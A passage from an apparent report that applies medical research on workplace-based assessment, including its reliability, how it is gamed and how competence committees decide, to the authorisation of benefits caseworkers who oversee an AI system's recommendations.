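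Collecting enough forms was easier than spreading them across assessors, activities and settings. The median resident had 87 observations by nine assessors, and 88.4% of residents had at least 30, but only 70.8% had 30 that also covered six assessors, six activities and four settings. For the typical resident, 27% of the ratings came from one assessor and 51% from one setting. A benefits agency that tracked only the number of forms would not notice if nearly all of a caseworker's ratings came from the same friendly senior.

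The figures apply to a resident's overall readiness across 11 activities, and Chen and colleagues warn against treating them as evidence for any single activity. Nobody has checked whether programmes that use 30 well-spread observations make better decisions than those that use ten.

### Other estimates, from five observations to more than 560

A Swiss study, *There is no “too small” for frequent workplace-based assessment* (Tessmann, Marty and colleagues, 2024), produced a lower estimate of the number of assessments needed. The researchers used a mobile app to collect 3,936 ratings of 295 trainee anaesthetists over five months. They concluded that 12 assessments would bring the reliability coefficient above 0.7 if four supervisors each rated the same three activities. Differences between trainees accounted for 21% of the variance, close to the share in the Taiwanese study. But the reliability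 analysis used only the 20 trainees who had a complete set of 12 assessments, and they may differ from the rest. The median trainee in the study had eight assessments by three supervisors, so most would have needed more than five months to complete the set.

At the University of Minnesota, Lister, Jaffer and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of Core Entrustable Professional Activities in the Internal Medicine Clerkship*, found that only five assessments, each by a different assessor, were enough for a coefficient of 0.80. This estimate is based on 72 of their 398 medical students and a single activity, taking a patient's history and examining the patient. If each of the school's 13 activities needed five assessments, a student would have to collect 65 in eight weeks, whereas the course required 24. The 0.80 is a generalizability coefficient, which is usually higher than Phi. In the Taiwanese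 data, ten observations gave a generalizability coefficient of 0.77 but a Phi of 0.65, so Minnesota's five observations and Taiwan's 30 are not strictly comparable.

Lister and colleagues attribute their low number partly to years of practice with the method, specially trained faculty who coach students and assessors, and a rating scale that the school had simplified over time. These explanations are plausible but untested. At the school itself, trained committees decide whether to entrust students with an activity, and they use evidence from all the required clinical placements rather than relying on five forms.

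*How well do workplace-based assessments support summative entrustment decisions?* (Ryan, Gielissen and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison across institutions, and its results are much less encouraging. It reports 77 analyses of 53,565 assessments from seven medical schools. In 59 of them, differences between students accounted for less than 10% of the variance. The number of observations needed for a Phi of 0.7 ranged from three to more than 560, with a median of 60. The schools had tried designated assessors, different scales and different activities, but none consistently helped. Ryan and colleagues conclude that the forms may be useful for feedback but are not consistently reliable enough for high-stakes decisions.

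This is a serious warning for a benefits agency, because a new scheme with inexperienced assessors is more likely to start out like a typical school in this comparison than like Minnesota.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The lowest and highest figures come from two small studies. In the Canadian study, *Teaching and assessing intra-operative consultations in competency-based medical education* (Gomes, Driman and colleagues, 2021), residents accounted for 5% of the variance. In the Chinese study, *Exploration of validity evidence for core residency entrustable professional activities* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2024), the figure was 78.5%. The two studies measured different things, so these figures don't show that one form from the Chinese study is worth dozens from the Canadian one.

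Gomes and colleagues had 73 forms on 12 pathology residents, who examined tissue while an operation was under way. Each form covered one case, usually the first of the day, which supervisors said was often easy. The average score was 4.72 out of 5. When nearly everyone scores close to the maximum, scores vary little with ability, and differences between cases outweigh that variation. Differences between forms for the same resident made up 48% of the total variation. With about six forms per resident, the reliability was 0.41. A resident would need about 35 forms to reach 0.8.

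The same data produced a coefficient of 0.91 for agreement among the eight items on each form. This means that an assessor who gave a high score for one item tended to give high scores for the others on the same form. An agency could easily mistake the coefficient for proof that the assessment is reliable, but it doesn't show that another assessor, or another case, would have produced a similar result.

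Li and colleagues asked trainers in a Beijing children's department to rate 37 residents every six months. Each form covered 15 activities and summarised everything the trainer had seen during a placement, so variation in performance from case to case had already averaged out. The residents came from three training years, which made the real differences between them larger.

Some of the 78.5% may also reflect a halo effect, in which a general impression of a person colours every rating. Li and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, since all 15 activities were on one form. Trainers took a median of 143 seconds to complete it, or less than ten seconds per activity. The analysis found practically no sign that any resident was better at some activities than at others, although breaking bad news to parents and writing medical notes are quite different skills. A manager who thinks a caseworker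 is good could likewise give her the same rating for every activity, and the scores would be just as consistent.

The mix of people in a study affects Phi even when the assessors are equally precise. In Taiwan, the variance between residents was 0.32 on the five-level scale, and the error variance with 30 observations was about 0.08, so Phi was 0.32 ÷ (0.32 + 0.08), or 0.80. If the residents had all been at the same stage and their variance had been half as large, Phi would have been 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.08), or about 0.67, even though each resident's average would still have been accurate to within 0.55 of a level.

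An agency that trains similar caseworkers together may get a low Phi because the caseworkers really are alike. This does no harm if they are all well above the standard. The agency should therefore also calculate the standard error and compare it with the distance between each caseworker's average and the standard. Reliability depends on the people being assessed, the cases and the assessors as well as the form, so a supplier who advertises "a reliable assessment tool" leaves out most of what a buyer needs to know.

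### Supervision scales and ordinary ratings

The rating scale is one of the few things an agency can change easily. It could use a supervision scale instead of grading performance as unsatisfactory, satisfactory or superior, as many older forms do.

Anaesthetists produced some of the first evidence that this helps. Weller, Misur and colleagues (2014), in *Can I leave the theatre?*, analysed 338 mini-CEX forms on which supervisors had scored trainees both on the usual scale and on their independence. The independence scores were much more reliable than conventional scores had been in earlier studies, and they identified some trainees performing below expectations. Correcting for case difficulty improved reliability further.

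A larger analysis of 7,808 forms supported this. Weller, Castanelli and colleagues (2017), in *Making robust assessments of specialist trainees' workplace performance*, compared each score with the supervision that a trainee at that stage would normally need for that case. This adjustment raised reliability, and nine assessments then gave a coefficient above 0.8. Because the adjustment accounts for seniority, the result suggests that supervision scales do more than separate beginners from seniors.

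*Assessing the utility of a novel entrustment-supervision assessment tool* (Dewhirst, Wood and colleagues, 2023) compared assessments in an Ottawa emergency department from the year before a supervision scale was introduced with those from the year after. Differences between trainees accounted for 21% of the variance in scores with the old form and 59% with the new one, across more than 3,600 assessments in each period. With the new form, scores also rose faster with each year of training. This is the most direct comparison of the two kinds of scale, though anything else that changed between the two years could have contributed to the results.

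Other results show that the scale alone isn't enough. The seven medical schools used different scales without any consistent gain. Gomes and colleagues used a supervision scale and still found 5%. Castanelli and colleagues studied two forms with the same kind of supervision scale, and trainees accounted for 19% of the variance on one and 10% on the other. An ordinary global rating scale can also do reasonably well. *Assessment in competency-based medical education for anesthesiology* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such form from Toronto reached a reliability of 0.70 with ten observations.

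On balance, the benefits agency should use a supervision scale and have the assessor note how hard the file was, but it shouldn't expect too much from a crude note. Taiwanese supervisors marked each case as routine or advanced, and residents scored 0.34 of a level lower on the advanced ones, but adjusting for this only reduced the residual from 40.1% to 39.1%. Weller and colleagues' 2017 adjustment was more detailed because it set an expected level of supervision for the type of case and the stage of training. The agency could do the same by asking its specialists how much help a caseworker in her third month should need with, say, a first claim for a spinal injury.

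### What combining the tools adds

Most training schemes use several assessment tools together. Castanelli and colleagues studied 67,405 assessments of 1,837 trainees and calculated how many assessments each tool would need if a college used only that tool.

| Tool | Variance due to trainees | Number needed for 0.7 | Number needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-source feedback | 37% | 5 | 7 |
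| Case-based discussion | 25% | 7 | 12 |
| Mini-CEX | 19% | 10 | 17 |
| Direct observation of procedures | 10% | 23 | 38 |

Multi-source feedback looks best partly because each result combines the opinions of several colleagues. Getting seven results would require asking all of them seven times.

A mixture of tools in which every assessment counts equally needs about 12 assessments to reach 0.7 and 20 to reach 0.8. Giving more weight to the more reliable tools cuts these numbers to 9 and 15. But 12 case discussions alone would also reach 0.8, so the main reason to combine tools is to cover more of the job. Castanelli and colleagues make this point about procedures, where dropping the least reliable form would make the scores more consistent but the assessment less complete.

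The weights that give the most reliable scores can also be wrong for the assessment's purpose. One of the 15-assessment combinations gives 65% of the weight to case discussions and 5% to watching procedures. Using these weights for the caseworker would reward her mainly for how well she talks about files. An agency that cares whether she opens the medical report should give substantial weight to watching her work, even if that requires a few more observations.

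A licensing scheme in Australia combined several types of assessment for a decision with much higher stakes. Nair, Moonen-van Loon and colleagues (2017), in *Composite reliability of workplace-based assessment of international medical graduates*, studied 142 doctors who had qualified abroad. Over six months, each doctor had at least 12 mini-CEX assessments and five case discussions, plus feedback from six colleagues. The researchers wanted each average accurate to within half a point on a nine-point scale, which requires a standard error of no more than 0.5 ÷ 1.96, or 0.26. The mini-CEX assessments and case discussions alone gave a standard error of 0.33 at best, and adding the colleagues' feedback reduced it to 0.24.

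With only one tool, the scheme would have needed 30 mini-CEX assessments, 32 case discussions or assessments from ten colleagues to be equally precise. Reaching a reliability coefficient of 0.8 would have taken 40 assessments, 18 of them from colleagues. Nair and colleagues prefer the standard error because it shows how far off one doctor's score could be, which matters when that doctor is close to the pass mark. Their 99 assessors had trained to a common standard, and more than half attended at least one further session.

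### An observation plan for the caseworker

In the five-stage scheme, observation matters most when the caseworker moves to stage 3, where a senior checks only a sample of her decisions, and to stage 4, where she works alone. Her authorisation covers four case types: renewals and first claims, each for physical illness or injury. The plan below spreads the observations evenly over these types and runs alongside the planted-error tests.

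| | Before stage 3 | Before stage 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 12, about one a week | 24 new ones, slightly more than one a week |
| Assessors | 4, with three observations each | 6, each seeing her once on every case type |
| Method | Eight watched files, four case discussions | 16 watched files, eight case discussions |
| Other evidence | Stop drill; sample of case notes | Repeat of the drill; new sample of notes; feedback from six colleagues |
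| Projected Phi | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Assessors' time for the observations | 3 hours | 6 hours |

The observations before stage 4 should be new because the earlier ones describe a less experienced caseworker. The time estimate allows 15 minutes per observation, including four to decide the file and a few to fill in the form. Ten new caseworkers would need 90 hours of observation across both stages, in addition to the 200 hours that countersigning takes.

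The projected Phi applies to her work on all four case types together. For one type alone, such as first claims for injury, she has only six observations before stage 4, and the same calculation gives a Phi of about 0.73. To authorise her for that type alone with a Phi of 0.80, the agency needs about 13 observations of her work on it, by six assessors.

Nearly all the statistics behind the plan come from medicine. The two projections use the Taiwanese variance shares, except the share for workplace setting, because she works in a single office. The thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8 are medical conventions, and the number of colleagues, six, comes from the Australian licensing scheme. The projections also assume that watched files and case discussions produce the same pattern of variance as the Taiwanese forms, which nobody has tested. The four case types, the 15 minutes and the balance between watching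 and discussing are choices made for this example.

The true figures for caseworkers could be better or worse. Benefit files may vary less than patients, which would make the residual smaller. But competent caseworkers mostly accept correct recommendations, so their work may look similar and their ratings may cluster near the top, as the pathologists' did. Assessors can reduce this problem by including some files with long or conflicting medical evidence.

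A small agency may not have six assessors. Until it has evidence that its own assessors agree, borrowing some from another office is safer than relying on two thoroughly trained ones, and the borrowed assessors could watch the caseworker's screen remotely. Evidence that training produces agreement is mixed. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Entrustable Professional Activities Framework* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026), five experienced assessors trained together before rating 30 hospital nurses, and general differences in strictness between them accounted for only 0.14% of the variance. However, Zhou and colleagues describe a randomised trial with 52 supervisors in which training did not improve agreement, with a coefficient of 0.40 for trained supervisors and 0.43 for those still waiting for training.

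Chen and colleagues could not measure agreement between assessors directly, because no two assessors in the Taiwanese data rated the same encounter. Agreement is easier to measure in a benefits office than in a hospital, because the agency can record the caseworker's screen, with the claimant's details hidden, and have several assessors rate the same recording independently. If their ratings differ by a level or more, the agency should settle what each level means before it collects any more forms. Once 30 or so caseworkers have gone through the scheme, the agency can estimate its own variance shares to replace the Taiwanese ones, although estimates from so few people will be rough.

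## How workplace assessments are gamed and what reduces it

The observation plan for the caseworker works only if people choose ordinary files, watch her handle them and write down what they saw. Hospital assessments often fail to meet these conditions, and critics call this gaming. The word covers four kinds of behaviour: choosing easy cases or lenient assessors, inflating ratings, filling in forms without observing anything, and fraud. These need different remedies, because a supervisor who rates a hard-working trainee too generously is doing something very different from a trainee who forges the supervisor's signature.

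### Easy cases and kind assessors

In many training schemes, trainees arrange their own assessments. Schwitz, Bissig and colleagues (2026), in *Entrustable Professional Activities in Residency Training*, interviewed eight trainee cardiologists in Switzerland, one of whom had never known a senior physician to offer an assessment. A trainee who always has to ask can also choose the time, the patient and the assessor. *Portfolio of learning in clinical training* warns that trainees may include in their portfolios only work that reflects well on them.

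Candidates for Britain's general practice licence chose which recordings of their own consultations to submit for assessment. *Examiner perceptions of the MRCGP recorded consultation assessment for general practice licensing* reports that examiners felt this choice influenced their marking. Some found it harder to judge certain skills from a consultation that posed little challenge, so an easy recording did not necessarily help the candidate. These are examiners' impressions and do not show how many marks a well-chosen recording was worth.

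An easy case may even lower the score. *The influence of students' prior clinical skills and context characteristics on mini-CEX scores* (Rogausch, Beyeler and colleagues, 2015) analyses 1,783 ratings that 512 trainers gave to 165 medical students in Bern. On a ten-point scale, ratings for highly complex tasks were about 0.23 points higher than those for simple ones. The Taiwanese supervisors gave lower ratings for advanced cases. The scales may explain the difference. The trainers in Bern judged students against their stage of training and could make allowances for a hard case, whereas the Taiwanese supervisors recorded how much supervision the trainee needed. If so, a supervision scale gives the caseworker more reason to pick easy files, although it is otherwise the better choice for the benefits agency.

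Choosing a lenient assessor is more likely to raise a trainee's score. In Bern, junior doctors rated students 0.55 points higher than heads of department did. Katz and Wang (2022), in *Comparing Entrustable Professional Activity Scores Given by Faculty Physicians and Senior Trainees*, found a similar gap in 2,226 assessments of 35 first-year residents at the University of Alberta. Senior trainees gave an average of 4.80 out of 5 and never less than 3, while faculty physicians averaged 4.56 and gave scores as low as 2. On these averages, a resident who had asked both groups equally often could raise her mean score from 4.68 to 4.80 by asking only senior trainees.

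Katz and Wang suggest that senior trainees may sympathise with juniors because they recently had to collect such forms themselves, or may not want to spoil a working relationship. But the assessors were not randomly assigned, so the two groups may have seen different work, and the study does not establish whose scores were more accurate. Katz and Wang also ask whether residents seek out lenient assessors, but they did not measure this. The opportunity to do so and the reward for finding a lenient assessor are well documented, but no published study seems to have counted how often trainees do it, or how often they pick easy cases.

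### Inflated ratings and the reluctance to fail people

Inflated ratings are the best documented of the four. Six months before their hospital placements, most of the Bern students had taken a skills exam in which they took histories and examined patients at nine stations under standard conditions. The correlation between their exam scores and their later average mini-CEX ratings was only 0.26, so the scores accounted for about 7% of the variation in those ratings. Ratings depended far more on the trainer than on the student. The weak correlation does not prove that the ratings were wrong, because an exam measures something different from work on a ward. Still, Rogausch and colleagues mainly blame generous marking, which gave strong and weak students almost identical high scores.

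Teachers at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg noticed a similar mismatch. In *Perceived consequences of Entrustable Professional Activities implementation on the clinical skills development*, Visser, Musonda and colleagues (2026) describe trainee family doctors who had satisfactory to excellent ratings at work but, in a skills exam, examined patients superficially and missed clinical signs. They call this a red flag, not proof of harm, and give no figures. The trainees may also have struggled with the exam's artificial setting.

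Medical educators call the reluctance behind many high ratings "failure to fail". Rudland and Rennie (2022), in *Failure to fail*, explain it as educators being unwilling or unprepared to report unsatisfactory performance. They comment on a study in which low evaluations became rarer over 15 years and junior staff gave fewer of them than senior staff. Clearer goals and earlier feedback may explain some of the decline by helping weak learners improve.

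Supervisors give several reasons for avoiding bad news and low marks. Scarff, Bearman and colleagues (2023), in *Assessor discomfort and failure to fail in clinical performance assessments*, describe supervisors who keep quiet about bad news because delivering it makes them uncomfortable. A supervisor quoted in *The stigma of underperformance in assessment and remediation* said that most trainees are high achievers used to high marks, so supervisors struggle to give them a lower one even when it is deserved. In *Exploring trainer and trainee emotional talk in narratives about workplace-based feedback processes*, a trainer recalls passing a poorly prepared trainee because "it wasn't a disaster" and because the trainee wanted to become a surgeon anyway.

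Supervisors can become more reluctant to fail weak candidates when their employers leave them to face the consequences alone. In *Faculty perspectives on factors influencing the passing of underperforming health profession students*, a study from Pakistan, most teachers knew of weak students who had passed, but only a few found their institution's policies clear or supportive.

Gomes and colleagues list two more assessor biases that could easily arise in a benefits office. In "back-scratching", an assessor gives a trainee high ratings so that the trainee will not give her low ones in return, which could happen wherever caseworkers also comment on their seniors. In "incompetence bias", an assessor who is unsure of her own skill avoids penalising someone else for the same weakness. Even a senior caseworker may be unsure of her skill when the AI system is new.

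This is strong evidence that supervisors rate generously and often withhold criticism. It does not show how many unsafe trainees have passed as a result, because that would require an independent measure of who was unsafe.

### Forms without observation

Pentlow and Field surveyed 46 orthopaedic trainees and 61 consultants in south-west England for *The educational value of work-based assessments* (2015). Among the trainees, 46% said that assessments took place retrospectively, as did 38% of the consultants. Such assessments aren't necessarily false, because a consultant may still describe an operation accurately a few days later. But the two groups also gave different accounts of feedback, with consultants saying they regularly gave it in 87% of assessments and trainees reporting that they received it in 63%.

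*Ticking the boxes* (Gilberthorpe, Sarfo and Lawrence-Smith, 2016) gives more direct evidence from an audit of 124 completed forms on 17 psychiatry trainees in one British health service trust. Each form covered eight or ten skills. On 39 forms (31%), the assessor gave every skill the same score, and three of the 23 consultant assessors completed 62% of those forms. Only 3.2% of all scores were below the expected standard. Assessors could mark a skill "unable to comment", for example record-keeping when they had watched only a conversation with a patient, but they did so for only about 5% of the scores.

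A trainee can be equally good at everything, so a form with the same score for every item does not prove that nobody watched. The audit was small, but it shows that a simple count can identify a few assessors whose forms need a closer look.

### Workarounds or lack of interest

*Misbehavior or misalignment?* (Strand, Gingerich and Daniels, 2025) investigates why even conscientious doctors fill in assessment forms badly. The study covered an internal medicine programme at the University of Alberta that required first- and second-year residents to attempt at least one assessment a week, and only residents could start a form. In 2018, a research assistant interviewed 16 residents and 27 supervisors within a few days of them completing a form.

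Supervisors and residents had come to treat the required forms as a reward for work done. One resident felt they had "deserved" a form for managing a patient while the supervisor was at a different hospital. A supervisor completed a form on an unsuitable case because refusing would have penalised the resident unfairly. The forms did not count towards passing or failing at the time, so the requirement to collect them was enough to cause this.

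The form also made high ratings quicker to give. The detailed list of skills was optional if a supervisor judged a resident ready to work independently, but for a lower rating the programme strongly encouraged supervisors to complete the relevant items. One supervisor thought this might tempt people to choose the top level to save time, and a resident wondered whether a high score meant the work was good or the supervisor was in a hurry.

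Strand and colleagues see much of this as rational, because people develop workarounds when a system stops them from doing their job the way they think best. In Alberta, supervisors had to use a single form both to advise a resident on one case and to inform a committee about her general ability. If she chose an unusual case to learn from it, a low rating would be accurate for that case but might mislead the committee. Some supervisors therefore wrote advice about the case and based the rating on the resident's usual work, which broke the rules but served both the resident and the committee. Stricter enforcement would not remove the conflict, so Strand and colleagues recommend treating workarounds as signs of where the system needs changing.

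They contrast this with the view that misuse comes from users' disengagement, which they attribute to Prentice, Benson and colleagues, whose *Workplace-based assessments in postgraduate medical education* (2020) reviewed 30 articles. On that view, people misuse the forms because they don't understand them, don't care or want to do the minimum, and the remedy is training and incentives. The two positions are closer than this contrast suggests. The review does link misuse to a poor understanding of assessment, but it finds that the interaction between users, forms and workplaces matters most, especially the relationship between trainee and assessor.

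The interviews show that some people had good reasons for bending the rules, but not how many of the bad forms those people produced. Fewer than a quarter of the eligible residents took part, and the average interview lasted under 11 minutes. The British audit is more consistent with disengagement, since a poorly designed form ought to affect all assessors, yet three consultants produced most of the forms with identical scores throughout. A benefits agency should expect both poorly designed forms and disengaged assessors. If it improves the form and a few assessors still give identical scores throughout, it should talk to them.

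### Fraud and secret use of AI

A record is fraudulent if its author knows it is false, as with an invented observation, a forged approval or someone else's work presented as her own. No published study seems to have counted forged assessment forms in medicine, so nobody knows how common they are. In one recent case, people hired to judge AI output secretly let an AI do it.

OpenAI relies on contractors to rate and criticise ChatGPT's answers, and some projects involve more than ten thousand contractors. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026, 404 Media) reports that several were fired for using AI to do this work. One contractor said that colleagues were caught "all the time". Another admitted using AI for "a little boost" and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which hires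 such contractors, told Cox that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

Internal documents and the company's statement support the anonymous accounts, so there is little doubt that this happens. How often it happens is unknown, because the only indications are contractors' impressions, which concern people who were caught. Cox also spoke to a contractor who had sometimes chosen answers at random or deliberately picked the worst, which a check for AI use would not detect.

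The benefits caseworker could do much the same by pasting a medical report into a chatbot and asking whether the refusal is right. The chatbot might catch some of the system's errors, but it might also overlook the same handwritten letter, and the agency has tested and authorised only the caseworker. She would also be sending a claimant's medical details to an outside company. An agency that thinks a second AI would help should measure its errors and introduce it openly.

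### How an overseer could game the checks

Nobody has studied gaming among benefits overseers, so the rest of this comparison is inference. The caseworker could learn to spot planted errors, much as airport officers could learn to spot badly projected images. If every planted file has a reference number from the same new range, she can read those files carefully and skim the rest. Assessors would then learn almost nothing from her catch rate about how she treats real claimants.

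Override quotas would create another kind of gaming. Suppose an agency worries that its caseworkers approve everything and requires them to override 5% of recommendations. A caseworker with 1,000 files then needs 50 overrides. If only 20 of the recommendations are wrong, then even if she catches every error, she has to overturn 30 correct ones to meet the quota. With a 1% ceiling, she could override only ten recommendations and would have to let at least ten errors through.

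The caseworker could also slow down only when an assessor is watching. She might open the consultant's letter and explain what it means during the assessment, then accept the system's summary the next day. The rating would accurately show what she can do but be a poor guide to what she usually does. If she knows the agency checks document logs, she might open every letter just to leave a record.

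Assessors can also game assessments. A senior who must countersign 300 files might approve them unread for a caseworker who has helped to clear the backlog, which would be the same kind of exchange as the one in Alberta.

### Random selection and unannounced planted errors

Nobody appears to have tested whether selecting cases at random or planting errors without warning reduces gaming. Both might, because gaming depends on being able to choose the cases or knowing about the test in advance.

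Random selection is easy in a benefits office because the files are already in a digital queue. Shortly before an observation, the software can pick an available assessor and a file of the required case type, so the caseworker can't save an easy renewal for a friendly senior. Random selection would be much harder in a hospital, where patients arrive unpredictably and, as the Swiss trainees pointed out, nobody is there to assess trainees on night shifts. To include enough hard cases, the software should draw part of the sample from files that specialists have marked as difficult. Random selection doesn't correct for an assessor who is generous to everyone.

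Unannounced planted errors are the best available check on a caseworker who is careful only when observed. Reviewing two files with planted errors each day takes eight minutes of her time, in addition to the work of preparing them. The agency should give different planted files to people who sit together, so that they can't warn each other, and give the files reference numbers from the ordinary range.

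One serious weakness of planted errors is that a caseworker may pass the test by secretly using a chatbot to find them. Watched files address this weakness, particularly if she handles some of them on a computer without access to other AI tools. If she does very well at her own desk and badly on these files, the agency should ask why. Nerves or a few hard cases could also explain the difference, so the agency should repeat the comparison before drawing conclusions.

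### Designated assessors

The University of Virginia's medical school gives some of its assessments to eight trained clinicians from outside the student's own team. Each has a fifth of a full-time post for the work and can assess the same student at most twice in each phase of the course. Bradley, Teal and colleagues (2026) interviewed six of them for *Understanding the Experiences of Designated Assessors*. The assessors try not to look at a student's earlier ratings. They take notes out of the patient's line of sight and stay silent unless the patient is at risk, though one said that keeping quiet was the hardest part.

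These arrangements plausibly reduce several problems, because the assessor owes the student nothing for earlier work, has time to watch, and cannot become the lenient assessor the student regularly goes to. But Bradley and colleagues studied the assessors' experiences and did not test whether their ratings were more accurate. Three of the four researchers had also helped to run the programme. Ryan and colleagues compared seven American medical schools and found that designated assessors did not consistently make ratings more reliable.

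These assessments take considerable staff time. Eight assessors at a fifth of a post each add up to 1.6 full-time posts. Each student needs at least 12 assessments, and the school allows up to two hours for each, so one student can take up 24 hours. A benefits agency would need less time because deciding a file takes minutes. If six designated assessors shared the 90 hours of observation planned for ten new caseworkers, each would spend 15 hours.

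When an outside assessor visits by appointment, the caseworker can also easily behave better than usual. Watching her screen remotely at unannounced times would reduce this, though the agency would have to tell staff beforehand that such checks take place.

### Separating feedback from decisions

Prentice and colleagues recommend that the people who give feedback should not also make the assessments that count. Strand and colleagues suggest that supervisors should document the work that best represents a resident's current level, and should not have to record every piece of advice. Both recommendations come from studies of people's experience, without a trial comparing the two arrangements.

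In Canada, formally separating the roles did not stop supervisors from treating each rating as decisive, as Cheung and colleagues acknowledge. Virginia deliberately combines them by having its designated assessors also sit on the committee that recommends whether students progress. One of these assessors found that the conversation straight after the observation helps the student most, while the written comments are more useful to the committee.

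The benefits agency could give the caseworker a coach who discusses difficult files with her every week and records no ratings, while other people carry out the 36 observations that count. She could then bring the coach a file that confused her without worrying about her authorisation. Coaching would require perhaps half an hour of a second person's time each week. The coach would still need to report a serious danger to claimants, and should tell her so at the start.

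### Fewer forms and shorter ones

British orthopaedic trainees had to collect 40 assessments a year when Pentlow and Field surveyed them, and those in London had to collect 80. Pentlow and Field estimate that 40 assessments, done properly, take more than 16 hours per trainee. More than 80% of respondents thought 40 was too many, and the most popular number was 18. At the same rate, 18 would take just over seven hours.

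Requiring many assessments also makes trainees depend on supervisors who may not be interested. One trainee in *The introduction of workplace-based assessment into postgraduate medical training in South Africa* described reaching the end of a placement anxious about the five required assessments, with no way to make anyone do them. This gives trainees a strong incentive to accept a form from anyone willing to sign. Schwitz and colleagues suggest requiring supervisors to complete a certain number too. This would share the burden, but it could also lead supervisors to fill in forms just to reach the required number.

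The agency can't just cut the number of observations, because by the Taiwanese figures a dependable decision needs about 30 well-spread ones. Eighteen might be enough for feedback but would be too few for a decision. Shortening the form is safer. For most observations, one supervision rating, a note on how hard the file was and two sentences of evidence would be enough. A high rating should require as much writing as a low one, and assessors should be able to tick "not observed" without giving a reason.

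Visser and colleagues plan to require fewer forms in Johannesburg and to bring back regular skills tests, up to four times a year. They have not yet reported results. The combination makes sense because a skills test gives the university a second source of evidence when workplace ratings are too generous, as the planted-error tests do for the benefits agency.

### Checking the logs

Finding suspicious forms can be inexpensive. The psychiatry audit analysed its 124 forms in a spreadsheet. Its findings were meant to lead to better training and a repeat audit, but there are no later figures to show whether assessors changed their habits.

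A benefits agency can check more, because its software records who opened which document and when. The patterns in the table are suggestions for a pilot, and each has an innocent explanation that the agency should consider first.

| Pattern in the records | What it may indicate | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| An assessor gives every caseworker the same rating | Ratings based on habit or kindness | The caseworkers are equally able |
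| A form describes an observation, but the assessor never opened the file | Nobody watched | The assessor watched at the caseworker's desk |
| The caseworker spends six minutes on watched files and two on similar unwatched ones | Care only under observation | She explains her reasoning aloud when someone is watching |
| Overrides increase in the last days of each month | A quota, official or not | Difficult claims are left until last |
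| Long, polished reasons appear seconds after she opens a file | Another AI wrote them | She used an approved standard text |

For the third pattern, the agency should compare files of the same type and length, and enough of them that one unusually long medical report doesn't determine the result. If the agency finds the fourth pattern, it should look at its managers before it blames the caseworker.

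An internal document that Cox obtained, which covers OpenAI contractors who review other contractors' work, provides some guidance on the last pattern. Reviewers must judge the overall pattern and not rely on a single clue. They may not use AI detection tools, because the tools are unreliable, and they are told not to explain why they suspect someone, since that would make AI use easier to hide. A benefits agency can keep its methods confidential while it looks into a suspicion, but not once it proposes to act against a caseworker. A caseworker who may lose her authorisation has to see the evidence so that she can point out, for example, that a polished paragraph came from the agency's own template.

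## Granting, renewing and withdrawing authorisation, and who should do it

Once the benefits agency has planted-error results, ratings and comments on a caseworker, somebody has to use them to decide on the caseworker's authorisation. Hospitals give this kind of decision to competence committees, and researchers have observed several of them.

### How competence committees decide

Curtis, Kassam and colleagues observed two committees at one Canadian institution during 28 reviews of trainee doctors (*Competence committees decision-making; an interplay of data, group orientation, and intangible impressions*, 2023). Reviews took just under seven minutes on average, and only five led to an in-depth discussion. Scores and comments sometimes conflicted. On one form, for example, the trainee scored 3 out of 5 but was described as totally independent. Members also knew that trainees asked for assessment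 forms after successful cases. One member worried more about trainees with only 4s and 5s, because they might be avoiding difficult work.

In *Inside Their Minds*, Ryan, Teunissen and colleagues (2026) asked 22 committee members at seven American medical schools to think aloud while they reviewed real student files. Members formed a first impression from averages and graphs, then looked for trends to confirm it. Conflicting evidence rarely changed their minds. They attributed a low rating to a bad day, or gave it less weight if they didn't know the assessor. Some members looked for proof that a student was competent, while others looked for signs that the student was not, so a student with few assessments can pass or fail depending on which approach the reviewer takes.

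Committees can also reach similar results in very different ways. *Reframing Validity* (2026) describes one Canadian committee that checked every item in every file and another whose chair summarised the data so that members could concentrate on trainees who needed support. Both judged that most trainees were progressing well enough. That could mean the shorter method is just as good, or that neither committee was likely to find a problem.

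A study of four Canadian programmes, summarised in *Programmatic assessment and competency development in postgraduate medical education* (2026), found that the weakest trainees took up a disproportionate share of committee time and led members to rely on informal information that is harder to defend. The decision may in effect be made before the committee meets. In *Residents’ Experiences of Learning, Working, and Developing in Entrustable Professional Activity-Based Training* (2025), trainees often took permission to schedule the meeting as a sign that the committee would approve them.

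None of these studies checked the decisions against what later happened to patients, so they show weaknesses in the process but don't measure errors in the decisions. The benefits agency can still guard against these weaknesses cheaply. A disability specialist, a senior caseworker from another office and someone who handles appeals could decide together, provided none of them has coached or assessed the candidate. Each would read the planted-error results before the ratings, see the comments without the assessors' names, and write down a provisional decision before the discussion. They should also know how ratings go wrong, as *Fairness* (2017) recommends for medical committees.

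The agency has to settle the burden of proof in advance. A caseworker who wants to decide claims alone should have to show that she can, so missing evidence counts against promotion. *Implementing Competence Committees on a National Scale* (2024) describes Canada's national design, which assumes that every trainee can succeed with the right opportunities and should have a pathway to certification. That is a good attitude towards training, but some caseworkers will never catch enough of the system's errors, and the agency needs other work for them, such as deciding claims without AI.

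### A borderline file

Suppose the caseworker asks to move to stage 4, where she would decide alone. Two assessors have each watched her 12 times, and both rate her ready. She has caught 40 of the 46 errors planted in the normal queue.

Averaging these results would hide the problem, because they measure different abilities. The assessors can vouch for her reasoning and notes, but neither is likely to have seen her face an error in 12 ordinary files. Two assessors are also too few, since the observation plan asks for six.

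She missed six of the 46 errors in the test, a catch rate of 87%, and her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 95%. Someone who catches exactly 90% of errors would miss six or more out of 46 about 31% of the time, so the result doesn't prove that she is below 90%. To prove that she is above 90%, she could have missed no more than one. The committee refuses stage 4 because the burden of proof is on her.

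The committee still has to decide what happens next, and the individual misses are more useful for that than the total. Suppose that 12 of the 46 errors depended on a handwritten letter, and that she missed five of those but only one of the other 34. The document log shows that she never opened the letter in four of the five cases. One assessor, who gave her the top rating, had also written, "Used the summary for the consultant's letter, right decision." The summary happened to be accurate on that file. A committee that read only the scores would not have seen this comment, which explains the test result.

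The committee also checks whether she could open the letters. If she couldn't, the agency has to fix her access and repeat the test. If she could, she needs practice on handwritten evidence, with feedback after each file.

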